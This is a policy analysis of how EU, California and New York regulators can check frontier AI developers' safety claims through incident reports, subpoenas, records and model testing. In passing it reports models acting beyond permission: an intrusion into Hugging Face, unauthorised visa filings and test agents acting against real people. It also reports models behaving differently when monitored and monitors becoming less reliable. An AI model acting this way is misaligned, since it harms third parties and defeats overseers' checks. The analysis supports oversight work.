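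New York would probably have reached the same result under its amended law, which was not yet in force. An earlier, broader version of the RAISE Act covered events such as a model acting without a user's request, or the theft or escape of a model, if they gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". A spokesman for the bill's author told the San Francisco Public Press that this could include events that had not yet led to harm (*California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*). The Hugging Face incident would have had a good chance of qualifying. The amendment that aligned New York with California removed this wording, but the oversight office can still consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. Nobody has tested whether it could use that power to cover incidents outside the statutory definition.

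Under the EU's Code, developers must report some incidents even if no one is injured. A signatory has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. The cybersecurity category includes cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident. The EU rules do not require an independent investigation after such a notice.

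### When the clock starts

The deadlines differ partly because they are counted from different events. Suppose a model escapes its developer's control on 1 March and seriously injures someone. On 4 March engineers read logs that make the model's role reasonably clear, and on 12 March the company's lawyers conclude that the event is a critical safety incident.

New York's 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to form a reasonable belief that one has. The report is due on 7 March if the earlier event starts the clock, which seems to be the intended reading. California's 15 days start when the company discovers the incident, but SB 53 does not define "discovering". The deadline could be 19 March or, if discovery means the lawyers' conclusion, 27 March. The EU's 15 days start when the company becomes aware of the model's involvement,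 so the report is due on 19 March.

These deadlines start only when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring may not have to report for a long time. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing. If Hugging Face had not noticed, even a strict 72-hour deadline might not have produced a report.

### Proposals to widen the duty

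To address weak monitoring, OpenAI asked California on 21 August 2026 to amend SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

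Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) notes in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI had lobbied against SB 53 a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told him that the new duties might be necessary but could also protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, for whom monitoring would be a heavier cost. Legislators could reduce that problem by applying the duties only to large frontier developers, as they did with safety frameworks.

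The proposal has another weakness if it is mainly meant to inform the state. A monitoring duty would help a company discover an incident, but unless the definition of a critical safety incident also changed, the company could detect a break-in like the one at Hugging Face and still not have to report it.

Any threshold based on stolen information would also miss some failures. An Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice form found the real one on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August 2026. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, says the department processed none of them and its systems were never compromised. The harm was slight, but the model had acted on an outside system without permission, and a regulator would want to know whether the company had promised in its framework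 to prevent that. A duty to report every such event in full could make serious cases hard to find among minor ones. Regulators could instead require a short notice for any unauthorised action on an outside system and a full report only for the more serious cases.

In a September order, Governor Newsom asked for advice on covering "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In November his advisers recommended widening incident reporting and shortening the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, according to a later CalMatters story. They also proposed that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to put "full incident reporting" into law. Wiblin points out in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that none of the November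 recommendations had become law by early December, and the legislature was not due back until 7 December.

Federal officials have also acted, but with less legal force. Hoefer reports that in October a White House task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for preparing for and responding to incidents.

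### Comparing one report with another

A regulator can learn more by comparing reports than by reading each one alone. Suppose a framework promises a biological weapons test before staff use a model extensively. The company's confidential summary for January to March says that most engineers began using a new model in February. The public transparency report for a model released in June says that the company completed the biological test in May. Both documents may be accurate, but if they describe the same model, the test was about three months late.

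The official may not be able to tell whether it is the same model, because the law does not require either document to include an identifier linking them. Using a fixed identifier for each model in every report would cost the company almost nothing and make this comparison routine.

Incidents can also cast doubt on earlier assessments. Suppose a summary filed in April states that monitoring would stop an escaped model within ten minutes, and in May a model stays loose for two days. The company may have made an honest but wrong estimate, left the monitoring switched off, or known in April that the monitoring did not work. The official cannot tell which from the comparison alone, but now has reason to look for the monitoring logs from those two days and any test results from before April. Because the company filed its assessment before the incident, it could not have tailored the assessment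 to fit.

Filings in different jurisdictions are harder to compare. OpenAI notified the EU but filed no corresponding report in California. The jurisdictions' different definitions explain the missing report, so it was not evidence of a breach. When several reporting duties apply to one event, an early report can be valuable because it records what the company knew before it had worked out its account. If a company tells New York that an engineer had disabled an alarm, then leaves this out of its California report 12 days later, officials have good reason to ask why. The omission may be innocent, since findings change during an investigation and both states allow amended reports.

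Officials can only make these comparisons if they see the reports. In California, developers report incidents to the Office of Emergency Services, but only the Attorney General can sue. SB 53 allows the office to share incident reports with appropriate state agencies, the Governor, the Legislature and the federal government, but does not require it to. The law's list of recipients does not include other states or foreign regulators. New York's office may send reports to "other governmental entities" and must consider sending them to the state's Attorney General.

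Both states can also let a developer follow an equivalent federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state rule. New York would still get a copy of each report at the same time as the federal authorities. SB 53 doesn't require developers to send California a copy, so the state could lose the document it needed for the comparison.

### When a false statement breaks the law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act forbid large developers to make a "materially false or misleading statement" about their implementation of, or compliance with, their frameworks. They also forbid all frontier developers, including smaller ones, to make such statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. The bans are not limited to official filings, so they could also apply to a blog post or a spokesperson's reply to a journalist.

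This gives officials a second way to bring a case. Suppose a company reports that it finished all promised tests before release, but it finished one a week after release. The late test may breach the framework, and the false statement may be a separate violation. The second violation can be easier to prove if the framework is vague but the statement is specific. OpenAI's statement in February that it was confident it had complied with SB 53 was an opinion, but its statement that GPT-5.3-Codex had completed the full testing process was a factual claim that an official could check against the company's records.

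The word "misleading" extends the ban to incomplete reports, since leaving out an alarming test result could mislead readers even if every sentence is true. "Materially" limits the ban to errors that matter, so a wrong date that changes nothing would probably not count.

Neither ban applies to a statement that the company made in good faith and that was also "reasonable under the circumstances". Suppose someone at the company wrote that all tests were complete because an internal dashboard wrongly marked one as finished. That person acted in good faith, but whether the statement was reasonable may depend on whether anyone had warned that the dashboard was unreliable. An honest company that never checks its records therefore takes some legal risk. Regulators will usually need internal messages or witnesses to prove what the company knew.

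Officials will also need developers to have kept records. SB 53 requires developers to keep any text they redact from their published documents for five years, but it imposes no general duty to keep test logs or drafts of a release decision. The EU's Code is stricter and requires signatories to keep documentation of their evaluations and safeguards for at least ten years. A California official could still find that a published statement lacked support, but might have no record to prove it false.

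### Broken promises and signed certificates

Regulators can also pursue false safety claims under American consumer protection law, and SB 53 leaves a company's duties under other laws in place. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has treated companies' broken privacy promises as deception since the late 1990s. No statute had required most of those companies to publish a privacy policy, but once they made a promise to customers, the FTC could act if they broke it.

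A claim is deceptive under the FTC's test if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer and is material, meaning likely to affect the consumer's choices. The agency does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive. In 2011, it alleged that Facebook had told users it checked the security of "Verified Apps" when it checked them no more than any other app. A developer that advertised a safety test it never ran could face a similar allegation.

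The FTC's deception doctrine applies less well to a promise in a safety framework. A company could argue that customers choose a chatbot for its price and quality and never read its commitments on biological weapons. Most of the people at risk from a catastrophe are also not its customers. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, which helps the agency, but a case about a company's internal deployment would stretch a doctrine designed to protect consumers.

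The FTC also usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It obtains an order, often lasting 20 years, that forbids further misstatements, and can then seek penalties if the company violates the order. Facebook paid no fine when it settled in 2011, but in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the resulting order. The new order also required its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to certify every quarter that the company was complying with the privacy programme, and a false certificate would expose him to personal civil and criminal liability.

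Congress introduced signatures of this kind for company accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company must sign each quarterly and annual report, certifying that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have evaluated the internal controls meant to bring important information to them. An officer who wilfully certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the law's requirements can face up to 20 years in prison and a $5 million fine.

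Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026, so its officers may soon have to sign certificates covering its statements to investors, including material ones about safety. The certificates would not cover whether the company had followed its safety framework, and neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires a named officer to certify this.

An executive who signs false accounts may still be acquitted. Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, was among the first people charged under the 2002 act, over accounts that overstated profits by about $2.7 billion. He blamed his subordinates, several of whom had pleaded guilty, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. In 2009 a judge in a civil case, where the standard of proof is lower, found him responsible for the fraud and ordered him to pay $2.9 billion.

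The penalties in SB 53 are civil too. Officials could more easily prove what a signatory knew if the certificate were specific. An executive who signs that the company "complied in all material respects" can later say that the legal team had reassured her. But if she signs that a named test ended on 3 March, that she read the result, and that the release followed on 10 March, officials can compare those statements with the logs.

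## Compelling documents and answers

Officials can compare an executive's certificate with the test logs only if they can get the logs. A developer may hand them over when asked, but a regulator also needs a way to compel a developer that refuses. The AI Office has a sequence of powers written for general-purpose AI models. In the United States, state attorneys general rely on subpoenas, which long predate the frontier AI laws.

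### From dialogue to fine in the EU

The AI Office usually begins with a technical compliance dialogue, in which its staff ask a provider how it assesses and reduces risks, and the provider answers voluntarily. This lets engineers explain unfamiliar methods without a lawyer checking every sentence, but it also lets a company say very little. In March 2026, before the office's formal powers applied, an official said that some smaller providers had been forthcoming while larger ones hesitated to share information (Bertuzzi, 2026, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance*).

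Next, the Commission can use Article 91 of the AI Act to demand the documentation that a provider must keep by law and any other information needed to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the provider remains fully responsible for what they send.

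Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a company that intentionally or negligently gives an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. For example, the AI Office might ask for every cyber test that a company ran on a model before release, and an employee might search only one of two databases and miss a test. If the search was careless, the Commission could fine the company even if it had kept every promise in its framework.

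The maximum fine for a bad answer is the same as for breaking the underlying rules, at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum of 1% for failing to comply with an information request, but Article 101 contains no such tier.

Article 101 lets the Commission fine providers for supplying bad information, but it mentions this alongside formal requests, so this ground probably doesn't cover a misleading answer in an informal dialogue. Providers also have a general duty to cooperate with the Commission. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, thinks the Commission can probably fine providers for breaching that duty, which might cover such an answer. A formal request is safer because the Commission can clearly hold the company to its response.

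If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92 after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, without first requesting documents. Until August 2026, companies decided whether to give this kind of access. OpenAI offered it for a new model while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

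Under Article 93, the Commission can then ask a provider to comply with certain duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The clause on compliance refers only to Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as technical documentation, copyright and the appointment of a European representative. It omits Article 55, which contains the duties to evaluate models and mitigate systemic risks. On a literal reading, the Commission therefore could not use this clause to make a company run a promised test that it had skipped. It could still fine the company, or evaluate the model and act on what it found.

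A provider can also offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding before closing the matter. For example, a company with a vague framework might commit to switching on a named monitoring system before staff use any new model. Officials could check compliance with that commitment much more easily than compliance with the original framework.

As a last step, the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act's rules, failing to answer a request or answering it badly, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure. It must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's response. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

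Articles 91 to 93 don't let officials enter a model provider's offices or question its employees. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes the AI Office's powers to do both for some AI systems, which are the products built on models. These include systems from the same company as the underlying model. Officials might therefore be able to inspect a company's premises because of its chatbot, but not because of the model that runs it.

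### What the 2026 procedural regulation adds

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) adds detail on how evaluations and fining proceedings work. It took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

Under the regulation, the Commission can ask for access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it, as well as every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also require the provider to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do.

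An employee's level of access could be more useful than the model's weights for checking whether a company follows its framework. An official with an engineer's account might be able to open the test logs directly instead of waiting for copies. But the access must suit the purpose of the evaluation, and a company could object that a folder of release decisions is not part of the model.

In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. There must be a risk of serious damage, for example to health or safety, and evidence that on its face shows a breach of the Act.

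Once the company receives preliminary findings, it has at least 21 days to reply. CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) describes an earlier draft that set the minimum at 14. The reply can be up to 50 pages long, plus annexes, and must be correct, complete and not misleading. The company can see the documents cited in the findings, with other parties' secrets blacked out. As a rule, only outside lawyers, economists and technical experts whom the company has named in advance can see the whole file without redactions.

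The Commission sets a deadline for each information request, and the 21-day minimum does not apply. A company that wants more time must give its reasons before the deadline passes.

The Commission has five years from a breach to impose a fine, and each information request restarts that period. If a company skipped a test in March 2027, a request in 2031 would give the Commission until 2036. The Commission must impose any fine within ten years of the breach, in this case by March 2037, not counting time the case spends in court. It can also reopen a case that it closed because of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information.

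### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers. Mondaq's article gives 29 August, but journalists were reporting the requests by the 26th.

The European Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, how they respond to outside safety recommendations, and how they monitor use after release. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, described these questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission separately asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules.

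Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that more than 30 companies had received requests about safety or copyright. He did not name them, and the figure comes from officials' statements to the press, not from a published list. If Euractiv is right that the figure refers to the copyright questions, the number of companies that had to answer safety questions is unknown and may be much smaller.

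Mätzler reports that the letters were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq's article, a company that receives a simple request about an AI system doesn't have to answer it, but risks a fine if it gives a false answer. Articles 91 and 101 don't make answering optional for requests about models. But Euractiv reports that the Commission would follow an unanswered request with a second one, and that companies would risk a fine if they ignored the second. The Commission seems to have chosen a gentler procedure than the Act requires.

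Before enforcement began, Christoph suggested asking every signatory of the Code of Practice to show how it was meeting its commitments. Instead, the Commission sent copyright questions to companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had ignored informal approaches. It left some advanced developers out of the safety requests because it was already in close dialogue with them. Selective questioning saves work, but it gives officials fewer comparable answers and leaves some developers' explanations informal.

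Virkkunen described the safety questions as mainly about how companies manage risk. The answers would help officials judge whether the measures are adequate, and would give them declarations to check later. To find out whether a company ran a particular test before a particular release, the AI Office would need to send a second request for that test's records. It may also have to wait with older models, because providers generally have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

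### Subpoenas in California and New York

SB 53 gives no agency a right to inspect a developer. It does not let the Office of Emergency Services enter a company's offices, test a model or demand the records behind a report. To investigate before suing, the Attorney General uses California's general law on state investigations, which allows subpoenas like the one OpenAI received in 2026.

The Attorney General can subpoena a company to produce documents or send a witness to testify under oath, and can send written questions under the same law. The Attorney General does not need proof of a violation to start. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the US Supreme Court held that an agency may investigate on mere suspicion, or just to check that a company is obeying the law. California's courts follow the same principle.

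If the company refuses, the Attorney General has to ask a judge to enforce the subpoena. The judge considers whether the state has authority to investigate the subject, whether the demand is specific enough, and whether the material is reasonably relevant. A company that disobeys the judge's order is in contempt of court. The AI Office can threaten a penalty sooner, because the Commission can itself fine a provider that does not answer. But in California, a witness who lies under oath commits perjury, and a materially false answer about the framework may also breach SB 53's ban on false statements.

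A subpoena can cover most of the records an inspector would want, but the company's own staff and lawyers search for them, decide which ones match the request, and send copies weeks later. An inspector on site could choose a log and read it immediately.

New York's oversight office will be able to expand what companies must report to it, but it seems to have no right to inspect them. The Department of Financial Services, which houses the office, examines banks and insurers under separate statutes, and the RAISE Act does not appear to give it the same power over AI developers. To get evidence of a suspected breach, the office will probably depend on New York's Attorney General, who can subpoena companies when investigating repeated fraud or illegality.

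### The records behind one promise

Officials get more from any of these powers if they can name the records they want. In the earlier example, a company promised to test every model before release and not to release any model above the threshold without safeguard S. On 1 March it set the threshold at 20 tasks. It finished the test on 3 March, switched on S on 9 March and released the model on 10 March. The table lists the records that could confirm or contradict this account.

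| Record | What it should show | What would count against the company |
|---|---|---|
| Release log | Which version outside users received, and when | An outside account used the model on 2 March |
| Time-stamped test runs | The version tested, the settings, and the result of every attempt | The test covered an earlier version or ended on 12 March |
| Threshold decision, with its editing history | The company chose 20 tasks before it knew the score | Someone changed 20 to 35 on 5 March |
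| Release sign-off | Who approved the release, when, and which results they had seen | The signature is dated 11 March |
| Configuration history of S | S covered every outside user from the first minute | S was off for business customers until 12 March |
| Staff messages, including objections | What people knew and disagreed about | An engineer warned on 9 March that S was not working |
| Computing records | The test used about as much computing as such a test needs | The machines were idle on the days of the supposed test |

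A single record can show that the company broke its promise, even if the company signed off on the release as compliant. To confirm that the company complied, officials need the records to agree with one another and refer to the same version of the model.

A dissenting message is weaker evidence than a configuration log, because the engineer may have been mistaken. But officials can use it to identify which log to request. If managers read the message before the release, they will also find it harder to argue that a later statement about S was made in good faith.

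### Why records made at the time are better evidence

Suppose the regulator asks in September whether S was in place at release in March, and the company replies that it was. Whoever writes that reply knows what is at stake, relies on colleagues' memories, and can leave out the two days when S covered only some customers. By contrast, a system recorded the configuration automatically in March, before anyone knew that a regulator would ask.

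American courts draw a similar distinction. They normally admit records that a business made as part of its routine work, at or near the time of an event. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway tried to use a statement that a train driver, who had since died, gave two days after a collision. The Supreme Court excluded it because such statements were mainly useful for fighting lawsuits, not for running a railway.

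A company can also falsify a summary by changing one sentence, whereas officials can catch falsified original records by cross-checking them against one another. Summaries are still useful as a guide to the files and as a declaration that officials can check against them.

Employees who expect an investigation may write with the regulator in mind, or stop writing things down. In Epic Games's lawsuit against Google, a federal judge found in 2023 that Google had failed to preserve employees' chats, many of which its system deleted after 24 hours. The judge later told the jury it could assume the lost messages would have hurt Google's case. An AI regulator could reduce the risk of losing records by sending the developer a notice to preserve them before it asks for any.

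### What a company can hold back

The company searches its own records, so it can send the favourable ones and leave out the rest. In a case under the EU's law on foreign subsidies, the Commission has provisionally concluded that the online retailer Temu failed to comply with several requests for information, including about its IT systems and specific business records, according to the law firm Sorainen (2026). Officials noticed gaps in that case, but a carefully chosen set of test results may have no visible gap. Regulators can ask the company to describe how it searched and to confirm in writing that it has sent everything, so that leaving records out would make the confirmation false.

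Trade secrets are a better reason to limit who else sees a record than to keep it from the regulator. Under the EU's procedural regulation, the Commission can require a company to justify its secrecy claims document by document and supply a redacted version for others. If the company does not, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. In California, a state officer who improperly discloses subpoenaed records commits a crime. Officials could read the most sensitive files, such as instructions for eliciting dangerous answers from a model, at the company instead of taking copies.

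Legal privilege is harder to overcome, because it lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice. An American company could route awkward discussions about a release through its legal department. But privilege does not cover the underlying facts, so a test log does not become secret when someone emails it to a lawyer. After a data breach at Capital One, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report from the security firm Mandiant. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report, because the bank would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. In competition cases, EU courts protect correspondence with independent lawyers but not with a company's own in-house lawyers, and they may take the same approach under the AI Act.

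A company can also send more than officials can read. If a request for everything about cyber safety produces two million messages, an official reading 50 an hour would need 40,000 hours, or about 20 working years, to finish. A request for the seven kinds of record in the table for one release might produce a few hundred files. Software can search a larger collection, but officials still need to know which versions, dates and people to search for.

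Delay helps the company most when the model is already in use. A dispute over a subpoena can last months, and the company may have replaced the model by then. In urgent cases, the EU can impose interim measures. In California, the Attorney General could ask a court for an order, but would need evidence to support it. Records that arrive late can still prove a past breach and justify a penalty, if the company kept them.

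The hardest problem is that officials may not know what to ask for. Under Article 91, officials must specify the information they require, and a Californian judge can reject a subpoena that is too vague. But a company can answer a narrow question truthfully without mentioning the model that matters. For example, a request for tests of "released models" would not cover a model that only staff use.

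Officials can start by asking for lists of every model above a certain size, with its identifier and the date staff first used it; every test run, including abandoned ones; and the systems where the company stores decisions. They can then choose entries and request the records behind them. A company could falsify the lists, so officials would need to compare them with its computing bills and staff accounts. An attorney general can also put the engineer who compiled the lists under oath and ask what she left out.

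## What tests and technical records can show

Officials can check some of a developer's answers by testing the model themselves. Suppose a framework promises that a safeguard will stop the model from giving detailed help with a cyberattack. An official who asks for that help and gets it has shown the safeguard is weak or missing, even if the company's records indicate otherwise. Government testers regularly find such weaknesses. The UK government announced in December 2025 that every system its AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested remained vulnerable to some kind of bypass. Safeguards had improved, though, and testers needed several hours instead of minutes to find a general way around them.

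Officials learn less when a safeguard holds than when it fails. Suppose they make 300 attempts to get round it and all fail. If the safeguard let through 1% of such attempts, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, so officials can be fairly confident that the true rate is lower. But at a rate just under 1%, a million attempts by the public would still produce nearly 10,000 successes. The calculation assumes that the public will try similar methods and that the model behaves the same in tests as in ordinary use.

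Testing a model also shows very little about what the company did before the test. Suppose the company in the earlier example released its model on 10 March but didn't switch on safeguard S until 12 March. An official who tests the model in April will find S working and won't detect the two-day delay. The official also can't tell from the model's answers whether the company ran its promised hacking test before the release, or whether the head of safety read the score before signing. The official needs records or witnesses to establish these facts.

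### Volkswagen's cars in the laboratory and on the road

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests for years while exceeding the limits on the road. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion* traces this to 2006, when the company's engineers began designing a diesel engine for the American market. They realised they could not meet the new limit on nitrogen oxides, a group of polluting gases, and still attract enough buyers, so they wrote software to recognise the official test.

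Regulators ran that test on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. When the software detected the pattern, it turned the emission controls fully on. At other times it turned them down, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit, according to EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016. EPA tested only a few dozen vehicles a year, and neither its own checks nor the manufacturers' tests of cars already in use had indicated a problem.

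Outside researchers found the discrepancy during a project meant to show European legislators that diesel cars could meet strict limits, as the American versions apparently did. The International Council on Clean Transportation, the research group behind the project, hired CAFEE, an emissions research centre at West Virginia University, which tested three cars in the spring of 2013 (CAFEE, 2019). *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes how the researchers measured the exhaust with portable instruments while the cars drove five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the official test at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. The report does not name the models, but Fortune (2015) identifies them as two Volkswagens, one of them a Jetta, and a BMW. The legal limit was about 0.043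 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre.

| Car | On the road | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen Jetta | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km, a little over a third of the limit |
| BMW | At or below the limit, except about 10 times on a hilly rural route | Not tested |

The evidence was strong because the same two cars produced both sets of results. The researchers had found no fault codes in either car. They also started the road tests with warm engines, which should have lowered emissions in those tests because warm engines normally emit less than cold ones. The BMW showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most kinds of road. Still, Thompson and colleagues warned against generalising from three cars, and their measurements could not explain why the two sets of results differed.

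The Air Resources Board and EPA spent more than 18 months trying to get that explanation. They ran their own tests and asked Volkswagen increasingly specific questions, while its employees blamed innocent technical faults. The company also installed a software update that it presented as an improvement but that made the cars better at recognising a test. Its engineers admitted the truth to the Air Resources Board on 3 September 2015. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three crimes, including obstruction of justice for destroying documents, and to pay $4.3 billion.

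Regulators therefore learned from the road tests that something was wrong, but needed admissions and documents to establish who had caused it and why. In a civil settlement, Volkswagen agreed to test its cars on the road with the same type of portable equipment that had exposed the problem. An AI regulator can likewise vary its tests and keep them secret. But outsiders cannot test a model that only the developer's staff use, whereas anyone could get a Volkswagen and drive it.

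### Models that recognise a test

AI models can also distinguish tests from ordinary use without being programmed to. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of research by AISI, reports that models sometimes behave differently when someone is monitoring them. If officials find that a model behaves worse in use than it did in the developer's tests, they have weaker evidence of fraud than the Volkswagen investigators had, because the company's staff may have believed the test results.

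Many developers also use one model to monitor the reasoning text that another writes as it works. This text has become a weaker guide to what a model is doing. AISI warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) that several properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model are deteriorating. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that some are deteriorating faster than AISI's researchers expected. A framework that relies on reading this text may therefore become less effective even if the company follows it exactly.

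People can distort test results too. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which one leading laboratory tested 27 private versions of a model on a public ranking and published only the best score. It also cites a study that found strong evidence that about half of 31 models had been trained on test questions, which can inflate their scores. Officials should therefore ask how many versions a company tested, and keep their own test questions out of its training data.

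### Whether behavioural tests can support legal claims

In a May 2026 position paper, *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu argue that AI laws and guidelines increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, will not escape control and cannot contribute to a catastrophe, and that behavioural tests cannot provide this evidence. Testers see only what a model does, and a model that hides an objective during a test produces the same results as one that never had it.

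Seth and Sankarapu consider behavioural tests good enough to measure bias or to show that a model *has* a dangerous ability, but they object to using them as proof that something is absent. They compare the access that each law's evidence would require with the access that outside testers usually get, and call the difference the "audit gap". They conclude that no verification tool in wide use can close this gap for SB 53, but think special access arrangements could partly close it for the EU's rules on advanced models.

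Seth and Sankarapu are right that testers cannot prove absence in this way. Critics could object that aviation and medical regulators also accept tests that show only that failure is unlikely. Seth and Sankarapu reply that physics and chemistry limit how an aircraft or a medical device can fail, while nobody knows the equivalent limits for AI. The Volkswagen case is a further reason to doubt such tests, because physics limited those engines too and the tests still didn't work once the cars could detect them.

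The argument applies less well to SB 53, which requires a developer to follow its own framework, not to prove that its model has no hidden objectives. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that a company can satisfy the letter of a law with documents even when outsiders can't verify the underlying safety claim. They also say that their ratings depend partly on judgement. An official who only needs to know whether a company ran a promised test before release can find out from records, even if the test was poor.

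Regulators have difficulty checking compliance when a framework makes a decision depend on something being absent. If a company promises never to release a model with hidden objectives, an official can check whether it looked for them but not whether it kept the promise. A promise to run a specified search, and to hold back the model if the search finds anything, would be much easier to verify.

Seth and Sankarapu propose adding evidence from inside the model. One method is a linear probe, a simple program that learns to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In one study they cite, probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even at that accuracy, most flags would be wrong if deception were rare. For example, if one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, 100,000 answers include 100 deceptive ones. The probe would catch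 at least 95 of them but also flag 999 honest answers, so only about one flag in 11 would be correct.

They also accept that evidence from inside a model may be just as fragile as behavioural tests, because a probe can give consistent answers without measuring what matters. They therefore suggest a voluntary pilot that combines probes with two other methods: disabling parts of the model to see what changes, and comparing the model before and after its safety training. They think the simpler parts are feasible for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, but that the full set is not yet practical for the largest models.

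### What the government institutes do

Governments have specialists who test advanced models, but most of this testing is not part of enforcement. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a research body within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, often before release. Its staff remove many of the restrictions in the public versions, set the models difficult tasks and share the results with the developers. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* notes that AISI does not approve or ban models.

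AI developers voluntarily give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) access to their models. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic agreed to this after meeting the British prime minister in May 2023, according to ПульсХаб's *Внутри смелого эксперимента Великобритании в области безопасности искусственного интеллекта* (2025). AISI received £100 million, about ten times the budget of its American counterpart, but rarely revealed whether companies had acted on its findings, according to the same article. By January 2026 it had tested 22 models without naming them and published detailed results for only two, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*.

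The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in 2025. In August 2024, its predecessor signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to their models before and after release. These agreements are voluntary too, whereas the EU's AI Office can demand access to a model. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that CAISI and AISI use different methods, so the two bodies' results may not be comparable.

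A company that volunteers access can choose which model to offer, and when. An institute that wants to keep getting access also has a reason not to act like an investigator. Its files could still help a regulator. If an institute received a model on 20 February, the company can hardly claim that the model did not exist until March. The regulator would need permission to see those files, and companies might offer less access if they expected regulators to see them often.

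Testing dangerous abilities also carries risks. During one of AISI's cyber tests, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which was not part of their task. The institute reported this in August 2026 and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October it had tightened internet access and started monitoring tests in real time, and was able to resume most of its work, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A regulator with less expertise would need similar precautions before running such tests itself.

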